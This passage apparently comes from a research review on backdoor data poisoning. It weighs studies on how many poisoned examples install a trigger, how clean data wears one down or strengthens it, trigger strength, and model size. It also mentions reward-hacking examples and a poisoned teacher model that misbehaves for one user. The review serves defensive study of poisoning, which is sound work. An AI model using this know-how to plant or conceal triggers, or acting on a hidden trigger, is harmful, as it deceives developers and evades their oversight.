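Where the zone lies also depends on which behaviour the tester counts. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to give a fixed one-word reply to triggered requests. The share of triggered prompts that got this reply rose sharply to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, with datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Many models then also complied with the harmful request, but the compliance rate levelled off at 60% to 80% and varied more between runs. A trigger can therefore produce the one-word reply almost every time while producing compliance less reliably in the same model. Because the compliance rate had stopped rising, more poisoned examples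 of the same kind would probably not have increased it.

Tan and colleagues also found that models trained on few poisoned examples sometimes gave the one-word reply even without the trigger. The rate varied widely between runs, but fell close to zero once the number of poisoned examples reached 50 to 100. These models seem to have learned the behaviour first and to restrict it to the trigger somewhat later.

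In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort news articles into categories and used the length of the input as the trigger. A clean model already picks the target category 25% of the time, so a 25% firing rate here means no backdoor. With 90 poisoned examples, the firing rate averaged 91.4%, give or take 8.5 points, and it came close to 100% once poisoned examples made up about 5% of the data. After correcting for the 25% background rate, 90 examples changed the label on about 89% of the articles that the model would otherwise have put in another category.

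The 5% figure doesn't show that the fraction matters, because the count and the fraction rose together in this experiment, as they did in Lelle's. But Wen and colleagues show that clean data can make a trigger less reliable when it contradicts the poison. When they increased the number of correctly labeled examples with the trigger length from 20 to 100, the firing rate of the version that responds to one exact length fell from 97% to 78%.

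Pallakonda and colleagues report the widest spread between runs. They trained four agents on the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations, with different seeds, and the backdoors fired at rates of 23.1%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 99.7%. The final losses (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) were within 0.007 of one another. The agent with the weakest backdoor had the highest loss, but the difference was too small for someone watching the training to pick it out.

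Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor installs, not how strong it is. But every backdoor they count as installed fires at least 90% of the time, and they count the run at 88.6% as a failure, so strength can vary little among the successes. Their sweep shows how many poisoned examples a reliable trigger takes, and smaller numbers may well produce partial triggers.

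### Poison counts and training steps

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given firing rate depends on how the examples are grouped, which means the model doesn't learn a fixed amount from each one. In the Pythia experiments, they varied how often a batch contained poison (every step, every second step or every fifth) and how much of that batch was poison (10%, 25% or 50%). Models trained on batches with a higher share of poison needed more poisoned examples to reach the same firing rate. The frequency of poisoned batches hardly affected the number needed.

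The researchers hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned examples to learn the trigger. A gradient step is one update of the weights, in the direction that most reduces the average error over the batch. Ten poisoned examples contribute to one update if they share a batch, but to ten if they are spread over ten batches, and each of those updates starts from weights that the earlier ones have changed. The researchers leave this hypothesis for further work. They saw the effect only when many poisoned examples shared a batch, which they think is unlikely in a real attack.

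The number of steps can't be the whole explanation either. Pythia learned to switch to German in four steps when every example in the batches was poisoned. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned on one example at a time, took 50 to 90 poisoned steps to pass 80%. The models and training methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model clearly learns more from a step with a thousand poisoned examples than from a step with one.

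The learning rate, which scales each training update, also matters. When the researchers raised GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to 16 times its lowest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. Adding 99,000 clean examples changed that number much less.

### How clean training wears a trigger down

Clean training after poisoning weakens a backdoor, even though clean data mixed in with the poison may hardly matter. Souly and colleagues trained the late Pythia copy on five batches of pure poison and then on clean pretraining data. The firing rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. False alarms on look-alike triggers, which the pure poison batches had made more common, disappeared quickly, so for a while the backdoor became more precise as it weakened.

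Training Llama on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the backdoor's firing rate close to zero, however much poisoned data the model had been trained on. Examples that target the backdoored behaviour work far faster. The firing rate of GPT-3.5-turbo's German backdoor fell below 30% after training on about 100 German questions with English answers.

Clean data *before* the poison can also matter. Twenty poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning left some of the backdoor in place when training finished, but twenty placed after 10,000 clean examples had no measurable effect. With only 1,000 clean examples beforehand, fewer poisoned ones were enough to teach the backdoor. The researchers have no good explanation, though they suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a point where the backdoor is harder to learn. The poison count therefore predicts the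 firing rate much better when poisoned and clean data are well mixed than when they come in blocks.

Three Pythia models learned the German backdoor from different mixtures of poisoned and clean batches. When poisoning stopped, the backdoor fired on nearly every triggered prompt in all three models. Its firing rate then fell at different speeds under clean training. In one model, the rate fell faster at first than in another, but was higher than in that model after 3,000 steps.

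A firing rate cannot rise above 100%, so well-learned triggers can differ in strength but have almost the same firing rate. Log-odds make the difference clearer. If a trigger fires with probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at 50% and have no upper limit. A trigger with log-odds of 5 fires 99.3% of the time and one with log-odds of 10 fires 99.995% of the time, rates that are hard to distinguish with a test of a hundred prompts. If clean training then lowers the log-odds of each by 5, the first trigger fires half the time and the second still fires 99.3% of the time.

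Even log-odds may not fully measure how well a model has learned its trigger. If a single number did, and clean training lowered it by a fixed rule, two models that started equal would stay equal, and a model that fell below another would stay below it. The crossing curves suggest that the backdoors also differed in some way that the firing rate doesn't measure, perhaps in which weights stored them. Souly and colleagues are cautious about this because they compared only three mixtures. Still, two models with equal firing rates need not have learned their triggers equally well, and there is no reason to assume that their internal traces are equally strong.

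### Threshold or steep slope

Tan and colleagues describe the transition to a reliable trigger as a sharp threshold, and Pallakonda and colleagues also write of thresholds, whereas Souly and colleagues fit smooth curves. If there is a true threshold, a model trained on less poison than that learns almost nothing of the backdoor, and a developer who could keep poison below that level would be safe. But smaller doses on a smooth curve leave weaker triggers that might still fire occasionally or grow stronger in later training.

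Some apparent thresholds come from how researchers measure. Researchers choose cutoffs such as a perplexity rise of 50 or a firing rate of 90%, and any curve that rises far enough will cross them. Testing widely spaced doses can also create an apparent threshold, as Lelle's first six runs show. In Anthropic's charts, the largest models' perplexity stays low for the first 100 or so poisoned documents and then climbs steeply, but it takes about another 100 to 200 documents to level off.

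Souly's smooth formulas don't rule out a sudden step. The search that produced them could combine only addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms, none of which readily gives a step. The researchers also warn that small changes to the data could produce a different equation. The published constants are coarse too. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/n)^(0.9^β), puts the 80% mark at about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000, well below the observed range of 50 to 90. Rounding 0.94 to 0.9 would be enough to cause such a gap.

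Steady learning can also look like a threshold. If each extra poisoned example adds 0.5 to the trigger's log-odds, the firing rate goes from 10% to 90% within nine examples, and most tests would find nothing before that. Lelle's averages fit this fairly well. Between 10 and 24 poisoned examples, the log-odds of the mean firing rate rise from about −4.1 to 2.7, or roughly 0.5 per example. However, the −4.1 comes from one prompt out of 60, and the clean model also failed on one, so the rise may have started anywhere from 5 to 15 poisoned examples.

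A smooth average may also hide a separate threshold for each prompt. Because Lelle used greedy decoding, a rate of 31% means that the trigger worked on about 19 of the 60 prompts. The average would rise steadily if the trigger began working on each prompt suddenly, but at a different dose.

Telling these possibilities apart would require closely spaced poison counts, perhaps 20 runs at each, and separate results for every run. If there were a true threshold, the trigger would work close to 0% or close to 100% of the time in most models, with few in between. Four runs per setting, as in the SilentCall sweep, are too few, because two successful runs out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Calculating each prompt's elicitation probability directly would also help. If that probability climbs steadily at poison counts where no sampled output shows the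 backdoor behavior, the model is already learning the trigger below the apparent threshold. Twenty runs at each of 15 counts would be 300 short fine-tuning runs, about twice as many as Pallakonda and colleagues carried out.

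## Why the same poisoned examples can teach a trigger or fail to

Suppose a model trains on examples in which Michael asks for a recipe and gets it in German, and nobody else in the training data asks for recipes. The model could learn to answer Michael in German or to answer recipe requests in German, since both rules fit every example. If it learns the recipe rule, a tester who gives the name Michael and asks for a short story will get one in English and conclude that the poison failed. A thousand more examples of the same kind wouldn't help the model learn the rule about Michael, because they fit both rules too. It would help to add examples in which other people ask for recipes and get them in English, since only the rule about Michael fits those.

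### Number lists that teach German

Clarke and colleagues created this ambiguity with training data that contain no German. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and kept only replies that were plain lists of five to ten integers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on those lists. A copy trained this way can pick up a trait of the model that wrote its data, even when the data look unrelated to the trait. This is called subliminal learning. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

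After training on 5,000 of Michael's lists alone, the model never answered Michael in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered him in German 72.0% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. The researchers call this homeopathic learning, after the mistaken belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Longer training alone does not explain the rise. The German rate stayed at 0% when the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture, which had 105,000 examples. They matched the steps only at the two ends of the curve, so extra steps may still account for part of the rise in between. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones hardly helped either. The rate never passed 4.0%, and the few German answers went to unfamiliar names about as often as to Michael. Deleting the names from every example brought the rate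 to 0% in all nine settings tested, some of which had passed 90% with the names in place.

They also held the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The firing rate was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poisoned, and fell back to 0% when every list was poisoned. The height of the peak is uncertain, because a separate set of runs averaged only 36.7% at the same share and had its highest rate at a 35% share. The zero at full poisoning matters more to a developer, because someone who checks a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone may be testing at 100% poison, where the backdoor didn't appear.

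These results seem to conflict with the near-constant poison count, where clean data made little difference. That is probably because Souly and colleagues added unrelated questions and answers, which don't help a model choose between a name and a task. When Clarke's team replaced all the clean number lists with unrelated general instructions and answers, the German rate fell to 0%. Replacing half lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the answers came from.

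But clean data can't make up for too little poison. This table gives the German rate at the end of training, averaged over three runs, always with 100,000 clean lists.

| Poisoned lists | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

The minimum of about 500 seems to depend on how many poisoned lists share a batch. With 500 poisoned lists, all nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples stayed at 0%, while two of the three runs with batches of 256, which held slightly more than one poisoned list on average, reached 24%. An average of one per batch isn't strictly necessary, because 1,500 poisoned lists still worked with an average of one for every two batches. Souly and colleagues found that putting more poisoned examples in each batch made each example less effective, but their batches held a hundred or more of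 them. Poisoning may therefore work less well when the examples are either too concentrated or too spread out.

### Old birds and cheating students

Clarke and colleagues tested whether homeopathic learning needs a hidden signal in lists of numbers, which would make it only a curiosity. They used bird names from an 1838 book by the naturalist John James Audubon. When Michael asks for a bird, the model gives an outdated name from the book, and when James or Alice asks, it gives one that is still current. Earlier research had found that training on the outdated names can make a model talk like someone from the 19th century about everything else.

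With 600 poisoned examples and no clean ones, at most 10.0% of answers to Michael had this 19th-century character. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google. A Gemma model trained on 100 poisoned examples, with the same total number of examples and steps, reached 7.7%. The most effective clean data were the modern names of the same birds whose old names Michael got, so little besides the user's name could explain the difference.

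The language model that scored these answers counted too many as 19th-century. A human rater checked 220 of the answers it had counted and found a consistent persona in only 55.5%. Many of the others contained only old-fashioned fragments. The true rates may therefore be not much more than half the published ones. The comparison still holds, because the fragments also appeared only in answers to Michael.

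In a third experiment, Clarke's team took the trigger from a safety technique called inoculation prompting. Developers sometimes have to train on examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits the way its work is scored. With inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to those examples that asks for the cheating, hoping the model will link the cheating to the instruction and behave well otherwise. The team used such an instruction as the trigger, and the clean examples were honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction. The team tested whether the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

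A model trained only on cheating examples cheated 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When cheating examples made up only 20% of the data, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary instruction. All the training sets had 970 examples, so the extra cheating can't come from more training steps. The trigger is weak and imprecise. A similar instruction that didn't describe reward hacking produced a rate of 9.5%, up from 5.0% before training, and this increase is roughly 40% of the increase under the real trigger. The researchers picked the epoch with the highest rate in each run, which inflates the figures a little. The same choice gives 5.4% for models trained only on clean examples.

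Not every kind of poison requires clean data to take effect. Training on risky financial advice alone made Qwen3-8B misbehave, and under an inoculation prompt the misbehaviour rate was already at least 44% with 200 examples. Adding clean data mainly removed the misbehaviour from prompts without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues found no homeopathic learning in that dataset.

### A patch that works on half the digits

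Partial learning is easier to see in an image classifier, because there is no sampling and no judge. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with the trigger, a white patch in the bottom right corner, and the false label 7. The clean images were digits from 0 to 4 without the patch and with correct labels. Every training set also contained the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, without the patch and correctly labelled.

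| Share of test digits read as 7 | 500 poisoned digits, no clean ones | 9,000 clean digits added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 with the patch | nearly all | nearly all |
| 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

A tester who tried the patch only on digits from 0 to 4 would conclude that the backdoor was saturated in both cases. But without the clean data, the network also classified 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had mostly learned to label those shapes as 7, with or without the patch. On the other digits, whose shapes it had not learned to label as 7, the patch alone usually failed to produce that answer.

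Adding clean digits meant that a digit's shape no longer predicted the poisoned label. All runs had the same number of steps, so the network also saw each poisoned digit less often, about 8 times with 9,000 clean digits compared with about 38 times without any. The patch still became six times as effective on digits that had never carried it in training. Adding 9,000 more correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead gave a rate of 6.2%, so the extra data had to come from the poisoned kind of digit.

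Averaged over all digits other than 7, with equal numbers of each, the trigger's firing rate would be about 60% without clean data and 82% with it. The tester could not tell from either number that the trigger is nearly perfect on five digits and unreliable on four, or that the near-perfect results in the first network are mostly illusory.

### A regression with two explanations

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of this process. It treats the German trait as a quantity that the AI model being trained splits between the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). It uses ridge regression, which fits the data while penalizing large coefficients.

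Let θ be the amount of the trait in the source of the poisoned data. Let b_task be the part that the trained model attributes to the task, and b_trig the part it attributes to the trigger. A poisoned example contains both, so the two should add up to θ. A clean example contains only the task, so its prediction should be zero. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimises

n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig².

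The number *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned one. The last two terms are the penalty. They have the same effect as if the model had already seen a few examples without any German, *a* of the task and *c* of the name. The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because the request and its format make up most of the prompt and the name is one word. A small adjustment to how the model treats the task can therefore have the same effect as a large adjustment to how it treats the name.

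At the minimum, a tiny change in either b makes no difference. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

c·b_trig = n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig),

(a + q·n_c)·b_task = n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig).

The right-hand sides are the same. Call their common value K. Then the trigger's part is K/c, the task's part is K/(a + q·n_c), and the part of θ that the model fails to fit is K/n_p. Those three parts must add up to θ, so

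θ = K·(1/c + 1/(a + q·n_c) + 1/n_p).

Dividing K/c by this expression gives the share of the trait that ends up with the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Clarke uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative constants. With 5,000 poisoned examples and clean examples of exactly the same kind (q = 1), the trait divides like this.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the trigger | Attributed to the task | Not fitted |
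|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 1% | 23% |

A chat question to Michael contains the trigger but no number list, so only the share attributed to the trigger can produce German. Without clean data, that share is almost zero, even though the model fits its training examples nearly perfectly. When clean data is included, the model fits the poisoned examples less well but has a much stronger backdoor.

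The formula also accounts for the minimum dose, because L can't rise above 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is. This limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 for 500. Adding unrelated clean data leaves L at 3%, because those examples have q = 0 and drop out of the formula. When the total number of examples is fixed, L is small if there are too few poisoned or too few clean examples, so it peaks at a mix between those extremes.

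The similarity between an L of 0.76 and a German rate of 72.0% is not evidence for the formula, because the researchers picked the constants for illustration and assume only that the firing rate rises with L. The location of the peak is a slightly better test of the formula, which puts it at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q), or 50% for q = 1. A peak at 30% would need a q of about 0.18, which seems low for clean prompts that differ from the poisoned ones in little more than the name. But the curve is quite flat near its top, and the measured peak moved between sets of runs.

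### Where the regression goes wrong

Some of Clarke's own results contradict the formula. Under the formula, L stays below a/(a + c), or about 3%, when there is no clean data, no matter how much poison there is. Gemma-3-4b-it fits this with 15,000 poisoned lists, where three runs stayed at 0% through 50 passes over the data. With 100,000, however, it answered Michael in German 54% to 84% of the time, and with 200,000 it always did, while it still answered other names in English. Enough poison can evidently resolve the ambiguity without clean data for contrast, at least in that model.

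The result also depends on when the name is added to the prompt. In the main experiment, the name Michael was already in the German-speaking model's prompt when it wrote its lists. When the researchers instead added the name after the model had written the lists, 30,000 poisoned lists without clean data were enough to make Qwen3-8B answer Michael in German in 28% to 70% of cases. The formula has no term for this difference.

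More data also doesn't always strengthen the backdoor. Another experiment used number lists from a teacher that misbehaved when it saw the name Michael. Training on a mixture of 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists led to misbehaviour in 70% of answers to Michael, but training on 150,000 of each led to only 26%. According to the formula, increasing both amounts should have raised the rate.

The regression also leaves out the training method. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Gemma reached rates of 88% to 98% with AdamW on a half-poisoned set of 30,000 lists. With plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights, the rate was 0% at each of three learning rates. Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA also taught the backdoor, but it vanished in later epochs in six of nine runs. A regression that describes only the best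 final fit can't capture a backdoor that appears and then disappears during training.

Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis. Its central idea is that clean examples of the same task leave the name as the better explanation, and the experiments with deleted names, unrelated data and mislabelled digits support this well. It also implies that prompts with the name should move activations much further towards German after mixed training than after training on poison alone.

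### Why some triggers are harder to pick up

In the regression, c also depends on s, the strength with which the model represents the trigger. Because c is proportional to 1/s², a name represented twice as strongly needs a quarter as many poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned examples and unlimited clean ones, doubling s would raise L from 0.25 to 0.57.

*Malice in Agentland* suggests that meaningful triggers can be much easier to learn than random ones. In its web-browsing agents, at a poison fraction of 5%, a meaningful 100-token phrase had a success rate of 98.2%, compared with 8.4% for a random string of the same length. Raising the fraction to 25% increased the random string's rate to only 59.0%, and that of a 500-token random string from 0.6% to 67.9%. Agents trained on the 100-token random string at the higher fraction also completed only 11.4% of their ordinary tasks, down from 21.6%.

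Trigger length had no clear effect. At 5% poison, the longer meaningful phrase did slightly worse than the shorter one (90.9%), and at 25% both fired almost every time. The longer random string did worse than the shorter one at 5% and better at 25%.

The researchers argue that a model needs more examples to connect random strings with a behaviour because the strings lack the patterns of natural language. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of randomness from that of familiarity. The random strings looked like the request and session identifiers that web software produces. A browsing agent processes many of these, and they rarely matter to its task, so an equally random string of a less familiar kind might have been easier to learn.

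### When a stronger trigger leaves a smaller weight

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that strengthening a trigger in the training data helps a model learn it only up to a point. They study classifiers that add up weighted features of an input and choose between two classes by the sign of the total. The poisoned examples come from one class, carry a trigger of strength α and are labelled as the other class. When the model is in use, the trigger has a fixed strength that does not depend on α, just as a sticker on a road sign has a fixed size whatever the attacker put in the training pictures.

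A stripped-down version of the problem has the same pattern. Suppose the rest of a poisoned example gives it a score of −1 and its false label demands +1. The trigger then has to supply 2. If the classifier gives the trigger a weight w, the trigger supplies wα. Training on n such examples with a penalty λw² minimises n(2 − wα)² + λw², and the solution is

w = 2α / (α² + λ/n).

The weight is small for a faint trigger because a larger weight would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. The weight is also small for a very strong trigger, which needs little weight to supply a push of 2. This table uses λ/n = 1. A push of more than 1 moves the example into the wrong class.

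| Trigger strength in training | Learned weight | Push at the same strength | Push from a trigger of strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.24 |

Training with a stronger trigger always helps an attacker who can use the same strength later. But if the attacker later uses a faint trigger, training at strength 4 works worse than training at strength 1. A trigger can therefore be unreliable in practice even when the model fits its poisoned training examples very well.

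Flynn and colleagues derive the full result for data with about as many features as training examples, where each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. With squared error, the average weight on the trigger has the form Aα/(B + Cα²), which rises to a single peak and then falls. They also prove that a peak exists for many other loss functions. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the attack's success rate rose and then fell in the same way for both a simple linear classifier and ResNet-18, a deep image network that the proofs don't cover. Accuracy on clean images rose as the training trigger got stronger. Poisoned images that are easy to recognise by their trigger interfere less with what the network learns about clean ones.

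More poison increases the weight on a faint trigger but can reduce the weight on a very strong one. When the trigger is very strong, the classifier fits the poisoned examples almost exactly, and Flynn's formulas then give wα = 1 + m, where m is the score that ordinary features give a clean example. More poison lowers m because the poisoned examples contradict those features. Suppose m falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Then wα falls from 1.8 to 1.6, an 11% drop in the weight on the trigger. A trigger at half the training strength now supplies 0.8 instead of 0.9, but it has to overcome only 0.6 instead of 0.8, so its margin doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If the noise stays the same, the backdoor fires more often despite the lower weight.

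The direction of the trigger matters as well as its strength. Flynn and colleagues prove that, for squared error, the classifier puts the most weight on a trigger that lies where clean data vary least, such as a white patch in a corner that is otherwise always black. The result might also help explain the random strings on web pages, where identifiers vary constantly and one more makes little difference, although a linear theory of images may not apply to language models.

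### Why networks that learn features are easier to backdoor

A linear classifier uses the features it is given, while a neural network can also build new ones during training. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* compares the two cases using a deliberately tiny model, which consists of a linear classifier plus a single unit that measures the input along one direction and squares the result. If that direction stays at a random setting, it hardly overlaps with the trigger, because two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost at right angles, and the model behaves like a linear classifier. If training can turn the direction towards the trigger, the unit becomes a trigger detector.

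Let π be the poison fraction and α the trigger strength, here the same in training and in use. In the linear classifier, poison tilts the weights towards the trigger in proportion to πα. The trigger moves an input by α in that direction, so the push on a triggered input is proportional to πα². The detector responds to the square of the trigger, and the coefficient it learns also grows as πα², so its push is proportional to πα⁴. Doubling the trigger strength therefore makes the linear push 4 times as large and the detector's push 16 times as large. This is why rarer poison calls for a much smaller increase in trigger strength in a network than in a linear model.

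With data modelled on handwritten 3s and 8s, 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1, the trigger fired 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. In both models, triggers also work better in directions where clean data vary little. The text of *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* mistakenly says the opposite, but its formula for the required trigger strength agrees with Flynn's result.

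When poison is rare, the maximum firing rate is the same with or without feature learning. It is Φ(S + 1/S), where Φ is the normal distribution function and S is the distance of each class from the midpoint between them, measured in units of the noise. Since S + 1/S is always at least 2, the maximum is always at least 97.7%. In this theory, a trigger that fires 40% of the time is below its maximum because there is too little poison, the trigger is too weak or the detector is poorly aligned.

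Partial learning inside a model might resemble the case of a poorly aligned detector. If the detector's direction only partly overlaps with the trigger, the trigger acts partly through the detector and partly through the ordinary linear weights, and either route can dominate. With 1% poison, the detector dominates once its overlap exceeds about 32% of the maximum. With 0.01% poison, the threshold is only 10%. Two models could therefore have the same firing rate even though one stores its trigger mainly in a dedicated feature and the other in a small change to its general weights.

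The main calculations fix the detector's direction in advance. When the researchers trained the direction too, in one simple setting, its overlap with the trigger was 95% of the maximum for a moderate trigger and 64% for a strong one. These results support the simplification fairly well, but the theory still doesn't account well for how steeply real firing rates rise. At a fixed trigger strength, it predicts that raising the firing rate from 10% to 90% takes about 50 times as much poison when a clean model classifies 93% of inputs correctly (S = 1.5), and nearly six times as much when it classifies 99.9% correctly (S = 3).

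Real transition zones can be much narrower. As the number of poisoned examples rose from 10 to 25, Lelle's trigger went from almost never firing to firing on every test prompt. In the tool-using agents of *Malice in Agentland*, the firing rate was 1% with 80 poisoned examples and 97% with 100. One possible reason is that a real network has to learn the trigger's direction and how to use it at the same time. A slightly better direction makes each poisoned example more useful, which improves the direction further, so a few extra examples could turn a weak trigger into a reliable one.

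## Model size and later training

The leading commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments, so it matters how triggers change as models grow. Souly and colleagues found that a larger model needs no more poisoned examples than a small one to learn a trigger. This does not imply that the larger model's trigger fires more often after the same number of poisoned examples. If 250 poisoned documents gave a firing rate of 40% at every size, for example, larger models would need no more poison, but their triggers would be no more reliable.

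### Three sizes and one dose

Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on reliability. They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens of text with a 0.1% share of poison, so neither the dose nor the clean data changed with size.

Each model then went through three stages of clean training, called post-training, that turned it into an agent for terminal tasks. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of requests and good responses, nearly half of them terminal tasks. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers, in this case about safety, to make a model more likely to give the better one. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with checkable results.

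The researchers tested two triggers. The rare-string trigger is the string of unusual characters from the earlier worked example. The ordinary-string trigger is any file path that contains a certain company's name, so it can appear in a normal request without anyone planting it. This table gives the share of single samples in which the backdoor fired after the last stage, as a mean over three seeds, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

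| Parameters | Ordinary-string trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
| 4 billion | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

For the ordinary-string trigger, the worst 4B run fired more often than the best 1.7B run, so size clearly made a difference between 1.7B and 4B. The 1.7B results are much less certain, because the highest rate is 17 times the lowest even though the models differ only in their seeds. A researcher who trained one model per size might have got 1.7% at 0.6B and 1.5% at 1.7B, and concluded that size made no difference in that range. Another might have got 25.7% at 1.7B and 37.2% at 4B, and reported a gradual increase. For the rare-string trigger, the ranges overlap at every size, so the trend in the means is weaker evidence that size matters.

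The 4B models had learned the general pattern but acted on it only about half the time. Their firing rate was 50.9% on paths that did not appear in the poisoned data and 50.0% when Hu's team repeated the test with paths from the training data, so a failure to recognise new paths does not explain the partial firing.

The figures in the table are for the more effective of the two kinds of poison tested. With the other kind, the final firing rate averaged 0.1% or less at every model size.

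Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The scoring may also matter, because a response counts only if it contains the whole command. A small model that links the trigger to a command but garbles it gets the same score as one that learned nothing.

### Fewer poisoned documents

The same researchers also trained models on less poison, but only once per setting. All the runs in this table use the rare-string trigger.

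| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Final firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | full dose (0.1% of tokens) | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 2.24% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | under 0.01% |

The 4B model trained on 2,500 poisoned documents produced the command in response to the trigger more often than the one trained on 50,000. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise, and they are probably right. The first model produced it in about 22 of 32,000 responses (0.07%), from 14 of the 1,000 prompts, and the second in about 13 (0.04%), from 8 prompts. Neither model produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor does seem to have survived. But some of the fully poisoned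 models produced the command in up to 0.06% of responses to untriggered requests, so the difference between 0.04% and 0.07% means very little.

Oddly, the 1.7B model trained with 50,000 documents fired on 2.24% of samples, far more often than the smaller or the larger model. Its rate was also higher than those of all three 1.7B models in the main experiment, the highest of which reached 1.1% after training on about ten times as much poison. Having less clean text (40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion) may have raised the rate, or the random seed may have. One run can't separate these explanations, so the low-dose runs provide little evidence about the effect of model size.

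With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never fired in any final model. The researchers tested the ordinary-string trigger at all three model sizes and the rare-string trigger at the two smaller sizes.

### How both results can hold

Both teams ran sound experiments, but they chose the amount of training text differently. Souly and colleagues gave every model about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models had to learn the trigger from the same number of poisoned documents mixed into more clean text. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, which was about 167 tokens per parameter for the 0.6B models and 25 for the 4B models. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document and extra clean text slightly weakens a backdoor, the two effects might roughly cancel when text grows with model size. When the amount of text is fixed, only the first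 effect would remain, and larger models would learn the backdoor more easily.

Souly's team reason in much the same way when they compare their results with earlier work on model size. But the cancelling can't explain everything, because clean data had little effect in their runs with half and twice the usual text, so an advantage of size would have had little to cancel.

The measures probably explain more of the difference. The perplexity test can show that a dose is sufficient at every model size, but it doesn't measure how reliably the trigger works.

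The behaviours also differ in difficulty, because Hu's agents had to reproduce a particular command after three more stages of training. The gap remains large after allowing for document length. The poisoned documents held about 200 tokens each in the command experiment and 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 gibberish documents should be compared with 2,500 command documents. The 250 gibberish documents were enough to install the backdoor at every model size, but the 2,500 command documents produced the command in at most 0.07% of samples.

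Even if the required number of poisoned documents is constant across model sizes for an easy behaviour, it may not be for a hard one. A command that a 4B model produces half the time and a 0.6B model hardly ever may need considerably fewer poisoned documents in larger models. These experiments can't show whether it does, because the runs with several doses at one size used one seed each and the weaker trigger.

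### Other comparisons of size

Before either study, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, had fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. They scored the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during fine-tuning. They then estimated the effect of model size, controlling for model family and the share of poisoned examples.

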